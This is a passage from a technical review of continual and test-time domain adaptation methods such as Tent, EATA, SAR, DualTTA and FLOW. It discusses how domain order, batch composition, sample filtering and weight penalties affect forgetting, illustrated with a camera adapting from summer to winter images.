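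Order can also affect how well the model learns each new domain. The average score covers every domain, so orders that start from the same source can be compared. Starting from PACS sketches, SHOT+ averaged 91.5 per cent when it adapted to cartoons, art and then photographs, and 75.9 when it adapted to photographs first. Cartoons presumably look more like sketches than photographs do, which would make the first pseudo-labels more accurate. Tent scored 69.6 and 69.8 on the same two orders.

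On DomainNet the pattern was reversed, and Tent varied more with the order than EATA did. Starting from clip art, Tent averaged 65.6 per cent in one order and 28.9 in another. Starting from sketches, it averaged 67.6 in two orders and 31.0 in a third. EATA stayed between 65.8 and 71.2 in all five orders. Adapting early to quickdraw, the hardest domain, does not explain Tent's failures, because quickdraw came fourth in both clip-art orders. Each figure is a mean of three runs, so the low ones could reflect one or two runs that collapsed for reasons unrelated to order.

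Liu and colleagues report source accuracy separately for five orders. Tent's accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.0 per cent after source training to an average of 93.2 per cent over the later stages, but changed by less than a point on the other four sources. RaTP lost between 1.6 and 5.9 points. Because each order starts from a different source, we cannot tell from these results whether the order of the targets affects how much a model forgets about its source.

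Rostami (2024), in *Continuous Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Stabilized Representations and Experience Replay*, tested all 24 orders of the four Office-Home styles and all 24 orders of the four domains in Office-Caltech, a smaller object benchmark. The method stores the images closest to each class average, including source images, and replays them while the model adapts. In the digit experiments, it stored ten images per class and domain. Rostami plots test accuracy on each domain learned so far, including the source throughout.

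Forgetting stayed small in all 24 orders of the Office-Home domains, and accuracy on earlier domains often improved as the model learned later ones. Accuracy on new domains varied with the order. For example, accuracy on art differed by about 20 points between an order where the model learned art second and one where it learned art last. When the model has stored examples, order seems to affect how well it learns new domains more than how much it forgets.

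Some transitions work in only one direction. Models that started from MNIST or USPS reached only about 20 per cent on house numbers, which are photographs with cluttered backgrounds. Rostami concludes that the source should be at least as complex as the targets. This advice is useful to a supplier, but a company that receives the finished model cannot choose the source.

Rostami also proves a bound on the error for an earlier domain. The bound has one term for each later update, equal to the distance the update moves the model's internal feature distribution, raised to the power 1/(2(d + 1)), where d is the number of feature dimensions. With a hundred dimensions, halving that distance reduces the term by only 0.3 per cent. The bound therefore grows with the number of later domains but barely changes with whether they are similar or distant, so it is little help in choosing an order.

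### Putting similar domains next to each other

Random permutations show whether order matters but not which order to choose. *Can Similarity-Based Domain-Ordering Reduce Catastrophic Forgetting for Intent Recognition?* (Mannekote, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tests ordering domains by similarity, using language models that identify what a user wants, such as to play a film or book a hotel. The models were fine-tuned on labelled dialogues from one domain at a time, without keeping samples from earlier domains.

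The study drew 22 sets of five domains and measured the distance between domains using sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. For each set, it compared three training orders: the path with the smallest total distance between neighbouring domains, the path with the largest, and a random one. Forgetting is a domain's best accuracy during training minus its final accuracy, averaged over all domains but the last.

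| | Forgetting, T5-Base | Final accuracy, T5-Base | Forgetting, T5-Large | Final accuracy, T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar neighbours | 0.321 | 0.457 | 0.199 | 0.724 |
| Dissimilar neighbours | 0.489 | 0.476 | 0.205 | 0.657 |
| Random | 0.484 | 0.431 | 0.201 | 0.751 |

Putting similar domains next to each other cut forgetting by a third in T5-Base (220 million parameters) but made no difference in T5-Large (770 million).

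Even in T5-Base the benefit is doubtful, because final accuracy did not change significantly. A model that forgets less but ends no more accurate must have learned less. Adding four fifths of the forgetting to the final accuracy in the table gives an estimate of the average best accuracy over the five domains, which is 0.71 for similar neighbours, 0.82 for random order and 0.87 for dissimilar neighbours. Much of the reduction in forgetting therefore reflects lower best accuracy.

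For T5-Large, Mannekote and colleagues report that order had no significant effect on accuracy either (p = 0.077). But their test statistic matches a comparison of only the two distance-based orders. Comparing all three orders, using the means and standard deviations in the paper, gives a p-value of about 0.02, with random order giving the highest accuracy. Order may have affected accuracy in the larger model, but the result doesn't support the similarity rule.

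The experiment measures only forgetting of earlier fine-tuning domains, not any loss of the general language ability the two models had before fine-tuning.

### Where one domain ends and the next begins

All of these studies take the domains as given, but the camera's owner would have to decide whether late November counts as autumn or winter. Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) show in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* that where the boundaries are drawn can change the measured forgetting, even when the data and their order stay the same. They split forty weeks of network traffic into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days and trained the same forecasting model on each version, using known outcomes as labels.

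Forgetting is measured here as the rise in squared error on earlier tasks, multiplied by a thousand. For the three cuts, it was 0.08, 0.11 and 5.71 with plain fine-tuning, and 0.20, −0.01 and 2.15 with replay of old samples. A researcher who used 9-day tasks would have found more forgetting with replay than with plain fine-tuning, and one who used 44-day tasks would have found less.

Some of the jump at 44 days may come from the measurement, because Filat and colleagues scale the forecast values separately within each task, so moving the task boundaries changes the scale. Their test covers only one dataset and only earlier tasks. Still, a single forgetting figure for a gradually changing stream is hard to interpret without knowing where the task boundaries were.

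### Several domains at once

In the 2022 EATA paper, Niu and colleagues shuffled all fifteen kinds of ImageNet-C damage into one stream of 750,000 images, with no boundaries between them. They measured accuracy only on the damaged images. They stored no labelled source data, although EATA uses 2,000 unlabelled images that resemble the source data to decide which weights to protect.

| Accuracy at the highest severity (%) | One kind of damage at a time | All fifteen mixed |
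|---|---|---|
| Unadapted ResNet-50 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Tent | 42.6 | 2.3 |
| EATA | 48.0 | 26.6 |

The left-hand column averages the paper's results for the separate kinds of damage. Tent restarted from the source weights before each kind, so its fall reflects both the mixing and the lack of resets. EATA had no resets in either test and processed the same images in both, and mixing them lowered its score by 21 points. The mixture was far less harmful at severity 3, where Tent scored 41.5 per cent and EATA 52.6, against 39.8 for the unadapted model.

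Shared normalisation statistics explain at least part of the loss. The channel described earlier has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on summer pictures, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on winter ones. A batch with equal numbers of each has mean 0.5 and standard deviation about 1.66. Normalising with these statistics turns a summer value one standard deviation above the summer mean into 0.30, and the corresponding winter value into 1.51. In separate batches, both would become 1. The later layers therefore receive different signals for features that are equally strong relative to their own domains.

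In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by changing the type of normalisation. Group normalisation and layer normalisation compute their statistics within each picture, so the rest of the batch doesn't affect them. The researchers compared a model's accuracy on a mixture of fifteen kinds of damage with its average accuracy when it adapted to each kind separately. A ResNet-50 with batch normalisation always did worse on the mixture, at both severities tested. A vision transformer with layer normalisation, adapted with Tent at severity 3, did about as well on the mixture as on the separate kinds.

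Changing the normalisation does not prevent collapse. Tent also failed on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation at severity 5, even when the stream contained only one kind of noise. The owner of a finished camera model cannot easily replace its normalisation layers anyway, because the new ones would need training.

Both mixtures combine different kinds of damaged photographs and include no undamaged ones, so these experiments do not measure how mixing affects source accuracy.

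The composition of batches also matters in ordinary domain adaptation, where labelled source data are available. In *Order Matters*, Napoli and White (2026) choose the images in each batch so that the difference between source and target features is close to the difference in the full data. On Spawrious, a benchmark that shows dog breeds against misleading backgrounds, this gave a target accuracy of 70.5 per cent with one standard alignment loss and 76.1 per cent with another. An earlier method, which draws one image from each cluster of similar images, reached 67.7 and 71.6 per cent. The new method also sets a minimum cluster size, so reordering may not account for the whole gain. It needs source images, and Napoli and White did not measure forgetting.

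### Runs of one class

Even within a single domain, the mix of classes can vary between batches in a stream. Suppose a channel has an average value of 2 on cars and 0 on pedestrians, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so normalisation maps a typical car to 0.71 and a typical pedestrian to −0.71, which later layers can tell apart. In a batch of only cars, the mean is 2 and a typical car becomes 0, as does a typical pedestrian in a batch of only pedestrians. Normalisation has then removed the difference between the classes, although the weights and the domain are unchanged.

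Self-training then makes the problem worse. Each entropy-minimisation step strengthens the class the model already favours. In a shuffled stream, updates towards different classes partly cancel, but during a run of cars most updates favour "car". A pedestrian picture that shares some features with the cars gets a higher "car" score at each step, and the run contains no pedestrians to correct this. Rewarding varied predictions in every batch would not help, because it would penalise the model for correctly labelling every picture as a car.

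A batch of one picture is an extreme case, since it can contain only one class. In the 2022 tests with severe noise, the unadapted ResNet-50 scored 2.2 per cent and Tent with single-picture batches scored 0.1 per cent. When Tent used a sliding window of the previous 32 pictures, it scored 28.1 per cent. A 32-picture window would not help with an hour of motorway traffic, though, because all the pictures in it would still show cars.

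In the 2025 paper, Niu and colleagues identified uneven class order, mixed domains and small batches as three conditions that distort batch statistics. They also studied collapse on shuffled images, so that class order played no part. At severity 5, the gradients first grew sharply and then shrank almost to zero as the model came to predict a single class, but at severity 3 they stayed in a stable range.

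Their first method, SAR, skips pictures with high entropy, which removes some of the largest gradients. For the remaining pictures, it finds the small weight change that would raise entropy most and computes the update at the changed weights. This favours flat regions of the loss, where a bad step does less damage. SAR also restores the source weights if average entropy falls too low, which happened three times in all their experiments.

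Their second method, SAR², also monitors whether the features favour one class, which is a warning sign for collapse. It averages the features, passes the average through the classifier, and measures how far the prediction is from an even spread across classes. If the classifier's final layer is linear, this measure equals the concentration score of Lim and colleagues plus a constant.

The warning is misleading during a run of cars, because the average feature vector should then look like a car. SAR² therefore stores a running average for each class, but no old images, and computes the measure from these averages. A pedestrian average from ten minutes earlier still counts while only cars pass. Niu and colleagues report that SAR² was 21.9 per cent more accurate than SAR on damaged images when class frequencies shifted during the stream, using a ResNet-50 with group normalisation.

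Other methods keep a small, class-balanced store of recent target images and adapt on it. ROID instead assumes that all classes are equally common and corrects its predictions accordingly, but on a motorway that assumption is false for months at a time.

### When an old domain returns

The company hopes that the camera will recover when summer returns. In the simple classifier of Hoang and colleagues, returning data can correct a drifted model or make it drift further, depending on how many mistakes the model makes on that data. Suppose the class means are 0 and 4, as before, and the estimate for class 0 has drifted to 1. If 10 per cent of the inputs the model labels 0 belong to class 1, all the inputs labelled 0 average 0.4 and the estimate moves back towards 0. If 30 per cent do, the average is 1.2 and the estimate drifts further.

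Experiments with real networks fit both outcomes. The collapsed Tent model did not recover on clean photographs. In the repeated-damage test by Lim and colleagues, accuracy rose from round to round with selective resets but not with fixed ones, because every full reset erased what the model had learned in the previous round.

The repeated domains in that test were all target domains. A test closer to the camera's situation would alternate summer and winter for several cycles and record accuracy on the first summer pictures of each cycle, before the model readapts to summer.

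### Which effects have been replicated

The evidence is most consistent for the damage caused by mixing. Tent lost accuracy on mixed streams in both the 2022 and 2025 experiments, and the 2025 experiments also compared several normalisation layers. However, the two teams overlapped, and both used ImageNet-C. Most of the evidence on class order comes from the same line of work.

Liu and colleagues and, independently, Rostami found that domain order changes how well a model learns new domains. They used different benchmarks and methods, but both kept old samples. The range of scores that Sun and colleagues list for SHOT on PACS is the same as the range for SHOT+ in Liu and colleagues' tables, so it does not count as a third confirmation.

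The claim that similar neighbours reduce forgetting rests on one dialogue corpus and one model size, and the result for task boundaries rests on one traffic stream. None of these studies makes the comparison most relevant to the camera, which would adapt the same source model to the same unlabelled targets in several orders, without stored samples, and test on held-out source pictures after each order. Feng and colleagues came close with their DomainNet sequence, but they ran it in only one order.

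## Experiments that change which data the model adapts on

The camera's owner can also choose which winter pictures the model trains on. Wrong pseudo-labels are another possible cause of forgetting, so leaving out the mislabelled pictures might protect summer accuracy as well as improve winter accuracy. Without true labels, though, the owner has to guess which pictures are mislabelled.

### Sorting pictures by entropy

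When developing EATA, Niu and colleagues tested whether a model adapts worse on images it is uncertain about. They took ImageNet images with moderate Gaussian noise, on which the unadapted ResNet-50 scored 27.6 per cent, and sorted them by the entropy of the model's predictions. They ran Tent on only the lowest-entropy or highest-entropy share, then measured accuracy on all the images. Low-entropy images contributed more to the gain than high-entropy ones, and adding the images with the highest entropy made the model worse.

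EATA uses two filters. The entropy filter admits an image only if the entropy E of the model's prediction is below 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. With ImageNet's thousand classes the limit is 2.76, which is the entropy of an even split among about sixteen classes, so quite uncertain predictions still pass. With ten classes the limit is 0.92, which admits an even split between two classes but not among three. Each admitted image gets a weight of e^(0.4 ln C − E), which on ImageNet ranges from 1 at the limit to almost 16 for a completely certain prediction.

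EATA's similarity filter removes redundant images. It keeps a running average of the model's predictions, weighting the old average by 0.9 and the newest batch by 0.1, and skips an image if its prediction's cosine similarity to this average reaches 0.05 on ImageNet or 0.4 on CIFAR-10. If the average is perfectly even over 1,000 classes, a prediction that puts all its probability on one class has a similarity of 1/√1000, or about 0.03, so the image is kept, while an image whose prediction is split evenly among three classes has a similarity of about 0.055 and is skipped. The filter can therefore also remove uncertain images, along with images of any class that has come up often.

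| Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 | Error, severity 3 (%) | Backward passes | Error, severity 5 (%) | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent (no filter) | 45.3 | 50,000 | 71.6 | 50,000 |
| Entropy filter | 43.0 | 37,943 | 65.7 | 26,694 |
| Both filters | 42.6 | 29,051 | 65.0 | 19,121 |

With the entropy and similarity filters together, the model learned from only 38 per cent of the images at severity 5 and still made fewer mistakes than Tent. The entropy filter brought most of the improvement, while the similarity filter mainly saved computation by reducing the number of backward passes. Among entropy thresholds between 0.2 ln C and 0.55 ln C, those from 0.4 ln C to 0.5 ln C worked best. Lower thresholds left too few images to learn from, and higher ones let in harmful gradients.

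All the errors in the table are on noisy images. Niu and colleagues also measured clean accuracy, but mostly for the full method, which includes the Fisher regulariser. In one ablation with severe Gaussian noise, they compared the full method with ETA, which has only the filters. The two did about equally well on noisy images, but ETA kept much less clean accuracy. ETA also collapsed on long streams. Selecting images therefore improves adaptation but does little to preserve accuracy on the source domain.

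Part of the reason may be that the filters do not reduce the total distance the weights move. The model still makes one update per batch of 64 images, about 780 in total, unless the filters reject every image in a batch. Each image that passes also counts at least as much as it would under Tent.

### Confident mistakes and discarded pictures

An entropy filter assumes that a confident prediction is usually right. Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, checked this against the true labels for EATA, SAR and DeYO, which all filter by entropy. DeYO also cuts each image into patches, shuffles them, and keeps the image only if the probability of the predicted class falls by a set amount. A scrambled stop sign should no longer look like a stop sign, so a prediction that survives the shuffling probably relies on texture or background.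 *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) still selects its images by the same two conditions as DeYO.

| Method | ImageNet-C: images used (%) | Of those, handled correctly (%) | Office-Home: images used (%) | Of those, handled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 11.7 | 60 | 29.7 | 49 |
| SAR | 13.1 | 63 | 31.8 | 59 |
| DeYO | 13.7 | 67 | 31.7 | 63 |
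| DualTTA | 25.8 | 77 | 42.6 | 79 |

For the three older methods, "handled correctly" means the model's prediction was right. On ImageNet-C, two in five of the images EATA trained on pushed the model towards a wrong class. On Office-Home, half did. The adapted model was right on 52 per cent of all the Office-Home images, so the filter picked images that were no more reliable than average.

The share of images that EATA uses is less certain. Niu and colleagues counted about 25,000 backward passes per 50,000 images on ImageNet-C, which is half the data rather than an eighth. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues used a higher learning rate for their ResNets, which may explain some of the difference.

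Uncertain images can also be useful. Press and colleagues found that Tent improved even when it trained only on images that the source model had misclassified. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that filtering by confidence may discard useful hard samples when the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

DualTTA, proposed by Nguyen Phuong and colleagues, uses some of the pictures that the model probably gets wrong. It changes each picture in two ways. One is DeYO's shuffling, and the other alters the mean and spread of the picture's features early in the network, which changes its style but not its content. Suppose the model gives the label "stop" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a sign. If shuffling cuts this to 0.3 and the change of style only to 0.8, the prediction seems to depend on the content, and DualTTA minimises its entropy.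 If shuffling cuts it only to 0.8 and the change of style cuts it to 0.1, the prediction depends on superficial features, and DualTTA maximises its entropy to make the model less sure. On 50,000 images with impulse noise, 71 per cent of the predictions it reinforced were right, and 82 per cent of those it suppressed were wrong. The table counts both as handled correctly.

The effect of filtering on target accuracy depends on the benchmark. On Office-Home, the unadapted model scored 59.1 per cent, Tent 61.1, EATA 52.3 and DualTTA 61.5, so EATA's filters did worse than adapting without a filter. On ImageNet-C, EATA beat Tent with all three kinds of network. With group normalisation it also beat DualTTA, by 45.4 per cent to 41.8. With batch normalisation, DualTTA led EATA by 2.7 points, but that comparison may be unreliable because the unadapted network scored 0.8 per cent, while other papers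 report 18. Filters seem to help most when the corruption is severe and there are many classes.

### Weighting pictures instead of discarding them

Several newer methods keep all or most of the data and change how much each image counts. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* argues that filtering is wasteful, particularly in medicine, where data are scarce, and that a lopsided mix of predicted classes is the more serious problem. In heavy fog, a ResNet-50 labelled 25.5 per cent of ImageNet images "geyser" before adaptation and 99.3 per cent after entropy minimisation, though only 0.2 per cent were geysers. A model trained on tissue slides from one hospital had the same problem at a new hospital, where it called 85 per cent of samples normal although half contained tumours, and adaptation raised this to 100 per cent. At another hospital, adaptation lowered the share called normal from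 63 to 52 per cent.

The remedy divides each picture's entropy loss by K × P, where K is the number of classes and P is the running share of pictures that the model assigns to the predicted class. In the fog example, a "geyser" picture gets a weight of 1/(1,000 × 0.255), or 0.004, while a picture assigned to a class with a normal share gets a weight of 1. EATA's similarity filter would discard almost all the "geyser" pictures because they closely match the running average.

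This weighting gives each predicted class the same total influence, which suits a balanced stream. If a model correctly labels 95 per cent of a motorway camera's pictures "car" and 5 per cent "pedestrian", each "pedestrian" picture counts nineteen times as much as a "car" picture. A motorcycle mistaken for a pedestrian would get the same extra weight.

*SPARNet* (2025) keeps the entropy threshold but also uses the pictures above it instead of discarding them. Pictures below the threshold have more influence on the weight updates, and the model learns from those above it through self-supervision, which does not need the predicted class. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* compares versions of the same picture rather than different pictures. It makes harder versions by hiding progressively more of the picture. To try to prevent collapse, it trains the model to bring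 its predictions for these versions closer together while keeping their entropies in order of difficulty.

Some evidence also favours strict filtering. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) studied models that match pictures with text, and found that accuracy on a set of difficult images rose steadily as the filter became stricter, peaking when only the most confident tenth passed. But that filter chooses among many altered views of one picture, so the model still has some views of a stop sign to learn from, whereas EATA's filter can remove every picture of a stop sign.

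### Going from easy pictures to hard ones

In source-free domain adaptation, the whole target set is available, so a method can postpone hard images instead of rejecting them. This kind of schedule is called a curriculum. *C-SFDA* (Karim, Mithun and colleagues, 2023) makes twelve altered copies of each image and treats its pseudo-label as reliable if the copies' average confidence is at least the batch mean and the variation between them is at most its own batch mean. Training starts with the reliable images, and the loss on the rest gains weight as training continues.

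| Target accuracy (%) | VisDA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Train on all pseudo-labels | 57.2 | 52.6 |
| Train on reliable pseudo-labels only | 85.9 | 67.3 |
| Full method without the gradual schedule | 87.1 | 68.6 |
| Full method | 87.8 | 69.0 |

Choosing the labels added 29 points on VisDA, though the version that chose them also balanced the classes. Pacing added 0.7 points on VisDA and 0.4 on DomainNet. Almost all of this curriculum's benefit therefore comes from what the model trains on rather than when.

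*ElimPCL* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller but still large effect of selection. The method relabels every picture by the nearest class centre, as SHOT does, and counts a picture as reliable only if this label matches the model's own and the entropy is low. It repeats this selection in every round, and the reliable set grows. Removing the filter lowered accuracy on VisDA from 87.9 to 76.5 per cent, a larger drop than removing either of the method's other two parts caused.

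ElimPCL probably forgets a great deal. In each round, it trains a new student whose encoder starts from a general ImageNet network, then mixes the student into the main model with a share that rises from 0.3 to 0.8. After ten rounds, the source model's original encoder weights make up about 0.01 per cent of the mixture. Any remaining knowledge of the source domain therefore has to come through the classifier's frozen starting point and the pseudo-labels on target images.

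*Robust Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation based on Curriculum Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model that outlines structures in eye and bowel images, and weights each image by its difficulty, measured by how much the adapting model disagrees with the frozen source model. An image that accounts for a share s of the disagreement in its batch gets a weight of 1 + α(0.5 − s), where α starts at 0.5 and shrinks with each pass through the data. In a batch of two images with shares of 0.1 and 0.9, the weights start at 1.2 and 0.8, and after ten passes they are 1.05 and 0.95. The weights only ever move towards equality, although the paper describes the focus as moving to hard images. Removing this weighting lowered the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 91.9 to 89.1 for the optic disc and from 81.3 to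 79.3 for the optic cup.

Higher target accuracy does not show that a curriculum forgets less. In Feng and colleagues' comparison on DomainNet, the methods that gained more on the target always lost more on the source. A curriculum might break that pattern by reducing the number of wrong labels, or it might just move the weights further.

### Choosing which pictures to store

A deployed camera cannot wait for a full set, but it can store a few dozen winter pictures and adapt on those. *GoTTA be Diverse* (Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues, 2026) compared several policies for choosing which pictures to store, separately from the adaptation method. The simplest keep the newest pictures or a random sample of everything seen. Class-balanced policies share the space among the predicted classes. The paper's proposed diversity policies also compare the model's output probabilities for a new picture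 with those for the stored pictures of the same predicted class, and reject the new picture if its probabilities are nearly identical to those of a stored one. Pictures of two different cars can therefore count as duplicates.

Their hardest test runs through the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C without resetting the model, in an order where the mix of classes changes sharply from batch to batch. The unadapted model reaches 56.5 per cent accuracy. Without a store, a method that only re-estimates the normalisation statistics reaches 24.8 per cent.

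| Pictures in the store | 8 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 30.6 | 50.5 | 64.9 |
| Class-balanced random sample | 62.9 | 72.5 | 76.6 |
| Class-balanced and diverse | 52.4 | 76.1 | 76.5 |

Class balance helped at every memory size. Diversity helped by 3.6 points at 32 pictures, made no difference at 64 and hurt at 8, although a variant that regularly recomputes the stored predictions reached 64.0 per cent at 8. Keeping the 32 newest pictures gave 72.6 per cent, as good as class balance. This is hard to explain, since the newest pictures in a stream like this should be about as imbalanced as the batch.

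The store barely helped methods that train on their own predictions. Tent scored 14.8 per cent without a store and at most 15.7 per cent with a store of 32 images, and EATA stayed near 23 per cent under every policy. All of these scores are far below the unadapted model's. Choosing better images corrected the statistics but did not prevent bad updates.

Five of the eight teams (Nguyen Phuong et al., Karim et al., Cheng et al., Zhang et al. and Alhuwaider et al.) measured accuracy only on the target domain, so any effect of their methods on source forgetting is inferred. The other three also tested the model on data it had learned before, but only Niu et al. did so for a rule that selects unlabelled images.

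### Seeing the next domain before its labels arrive

Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, study a model that gets pictures from each new domain before it gets their labels. For example, a city might install a new type of camera and need a month to label its pictures, during which the model must classify pictures from both the old cameras and the new one. At each stage the model trains on a labelled domain, then adapts in a single pass to a few thousand unlabelled pictures from the next domain, called the preview. The researchers then test it on every domain so far. The domain it has just learned serves as the source domain, and the preview serves as the target.

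The experiments covered up to eighteen test-time adaptation methods on six benchmarks and used the median result. These averages are for ResNets that stored no old images.

| | Accuracy on trained domains (%) | Accuracy on the preview domain (%) | Change on the domain just learned (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the preview | 50.6 | 30.4 | – |
| Adapt to the preview | 39.3 | 56.4 | −27.5 |
| Adapt with DOSE | 58.6 | 55.1 | −0.5 |

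Previewing the new domain's unlabelled pictures raised accuracy on that domain by 26 points, more than half of the 41 points that training on its labels would have added. But the model lost 27.5 points on the domain it had just learned, or 25.2 points when it replayed 200 stored pictures during training.

The normalisation statistics caused most of this. When the researchers tested two of the methods on batches from one domain at a time, normalising each batch with its own statistics, the loss on the latest domain shrank to 0.6 points without replay and 2.6 with it. Yang and colleagues, however, had found that restoring the statistics recovered at most a third of the loss. The amount of training probably explains the difference. A single pass over a few thousand images replaces the statistics completely but barely changes the weights, while offline adaptation makes many passes over its target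 set.

During each training phase and each preview, their remedy, DOSE, records the mean and variance of simple features, such as colour channels, for that domain. For each test picture, it then estimates the probability that the picture comes from the preview domain and weights the adapted normalisation by that probability, so a picture from an old domain is normalised much as it was before the preview. The estimate is a form of domain label and requires a few kilobytes of statistics per domain. In the camera's case, the supplier would have to record these statistics on the summer pictures.

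DOSE assumes that the preview contains only the new domain, so a mild, clear day during the winter preview would make the records less distinct. It also cannot distinguish domains that look alike but differ in content. Vision transformers, which have no batch statistics, gained only about a point from DOSE on average. With one transformer on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, DOSE combined with CoTTA scored 62.6 points below the model that ignored the preview.

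### Giving easy examples more weight

The clearest evidence that the choice of data can protect old knowledge comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) assume that the original data are gone but the new data have labels. Their method, FLOW, first runs the pre-trained model on every new example and records its loss ℓ. It then fine-tunes the model with a fixed weight of e^(−ℓ/τ) on each example, where τ is the median loss. An example the model already gets right with certainty has weight 1, one with the median loss has weight 0.37, and one with twice the median loss has weight 0.14.

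They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from ImageNet on each of six other image datasets and tested it on ImageNet again.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the new data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79.0 | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 36.9 | 91.8 |
| Training only the classifier | 79.0 | 76.5 |
| FLOW | 76.1 | 86.3 |

FLOW scored 5.5 points lower than standard fine-tuning on the new data but 39 points higher on ImageNet. The researchers put back the original classifier and batch normalisation layers before the ImageNet test, so the 42-point loss under standard fine-tuning comes from the other weights. Restoring the original layers also means that a user would need to know which task each picture belongs to.

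The same weighting also reduced forgetting in language models fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 28.4 to 16.8 per cent on a programming test after standard fine-tuning, but only to 26.8 with FLOW. Its mathematics score was 62.6 per cent with FLOW and 63.4 with standard fine-tuning. Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 fell from 38.0 to 17.8 per cent in programming with standard fine-tuning, but only to 36.0 with FLOW. Its mathematics score was 1.4 points lower with FLOW than with standard fine-tuning.

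A linear model shows why this works. Suppose the best weights for the old and new tasks differ by a vector e. The old model's error on a new example depends on how far the input points along e, so FLOW reduces the influence of the examples that push the weights in that direction. With uncorrelated, normally distributed inputs and the step sizes that Sanyal and colleagues use, standard fine-tuning covers the whole distance in one step, while FLOW covers about 19 per cent of the remaining distance at each step and has 13 per cent left after ten. The weights still reach the new solution if training goes on long enough, so in this model FLOW delays forgetting and the owner has to stop training in time.

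EATA's weight, e^(0.4 ln C − E), has the same form, with entropy in place of the loss. The two methods weight confident mistakes differently. If a model with a thousand classes calls a snow-covered stop sign a yield sign with probability 0.9 and a stop sign with probability 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 and EATA gives the image a weight of 11. Another stop sign, which the model classifies correctly with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, has an entropy of 0.69 and gets a weight of 8. With τ equal to 1, FLOW would give the two images weights of 0.10 and 0.55, because it uses the labels. FLOW also fixes each image's weight before training, whereas EATA recomputes it as the model changes, so a mistake gains weight as the model grows more confident in it.

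## Trials of methods that limit which weights can change

Choosing better pictures makes the updates more accurate but does not limit how far they move the weights from the source model. Other methods limit this movement by penalising distance from the source weights, freezing part of the network, or training so few parameters that most of the source model cannot change.

### The Fisher regulariser

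The expansion of the source loss implies that a move in a steeply curved direction does more harm than an equally long move in a flat one, so a good penalty should be stricter in the steep directions. The camera's owner cannot measure the curvature without labelled summer pictures. EATA, the method of Niu and colleagues, estimates a substitute for it from unlabelled ones:

1. The owner collects a small set of unlabelled pictures that resemble the source data.
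2. The source model gives each picture a pseudo-label.
3. For each picture, the owner computes the slope of the loss with respect to every adaptable weight, measured at the source weights, and squares it. The average of these squares over the pictures is the weight's importance, ωᵢ.
4. During adaptation, EATA adds β Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)² to the entropy loss. Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ⁰ is its source value, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

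The name comes from Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much information data provide about a parameter. EATA computes the importances once and uses them for every later domain. Squared slopes are tiny in a large network, so EATA sets β to 2,000 on ImageNet to bring the penalty to about the size of the entropy loss. On CIFAR-10, β is 1.

Suppose a model has two adaptable weights, a and b, both equal to 1 in the source model, and the owner has two clear summer pictures.

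| | Weight a | Weight b |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss on picture 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Slope of the loss on picture 2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Importance (average squared slope) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Value at which the weight settles | 1.1 | 2.0 |

To get the last row, suppose that raising either weight by one unit lowers the entropy on winter pictures by 0.02, and that β is 1. Without a penalty, gradient descent would keep raising both weights all winter. The penalty on a change of d has a slope of 2ωd, which reaches 0.02 and stops the weights once a has risen by 0.1 and b by 1.0. If the importances equal the true curvatures, the source loss rises by ½(0.10 × 0.1² + 0.01 × 1.0²) = 0.0055. Raising both weights by 0.55 would lower the entropy by the same amount but raise the source loss by 0.017, three times as much.

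As the example shows, such a penalty should matter most in long runs, because it barely slows the first few updates but stops the weights from drifting indefinitely under a constant pull. It does not protect weights whose importance is near zero, and the importances describe the source loss only close to the source weights.

Pseudo-labels also distort the importances. With two classes, if the model assigns probability p to the class it predicts, the squared slope of the loss with respect to the score is (1 − p)², while the curvature is p(1 − p). A picture with p = 0.6 therefore counts sixteen times as much as one with p = 0.9, although its curvature is less than three times as large. The importances depend mostly on the pictures for which the source model is least confident, which may be one reason a few pictures are not enough.

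### What the penalty achieved

EATA's clean accuracy stayed very close to the original throughout the run without resets in which Tent collapsed. The filters alone kept much less clean accuracy in the test with Gaussian noise, so the penalty was mainly responsible for preserving it.

The penalty barely reduced accuracy on the damaged images. When the model restarted from the source weights before each of the fifteen kinds of damage, average accuracy was 48.1 per cent with the filters alone and 47.8 per cent with the penalty added. EATA without any resets scored 48.0 per cent. The penalty uses only 9.8 megabytes of extra graphics memory, because EATA adapts only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers.

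The clean-accuracy result comes from the lenient protocol, which lets the model readapt to clean images, so it does not apply to a single clear image that arrives during a week of snowy ones.

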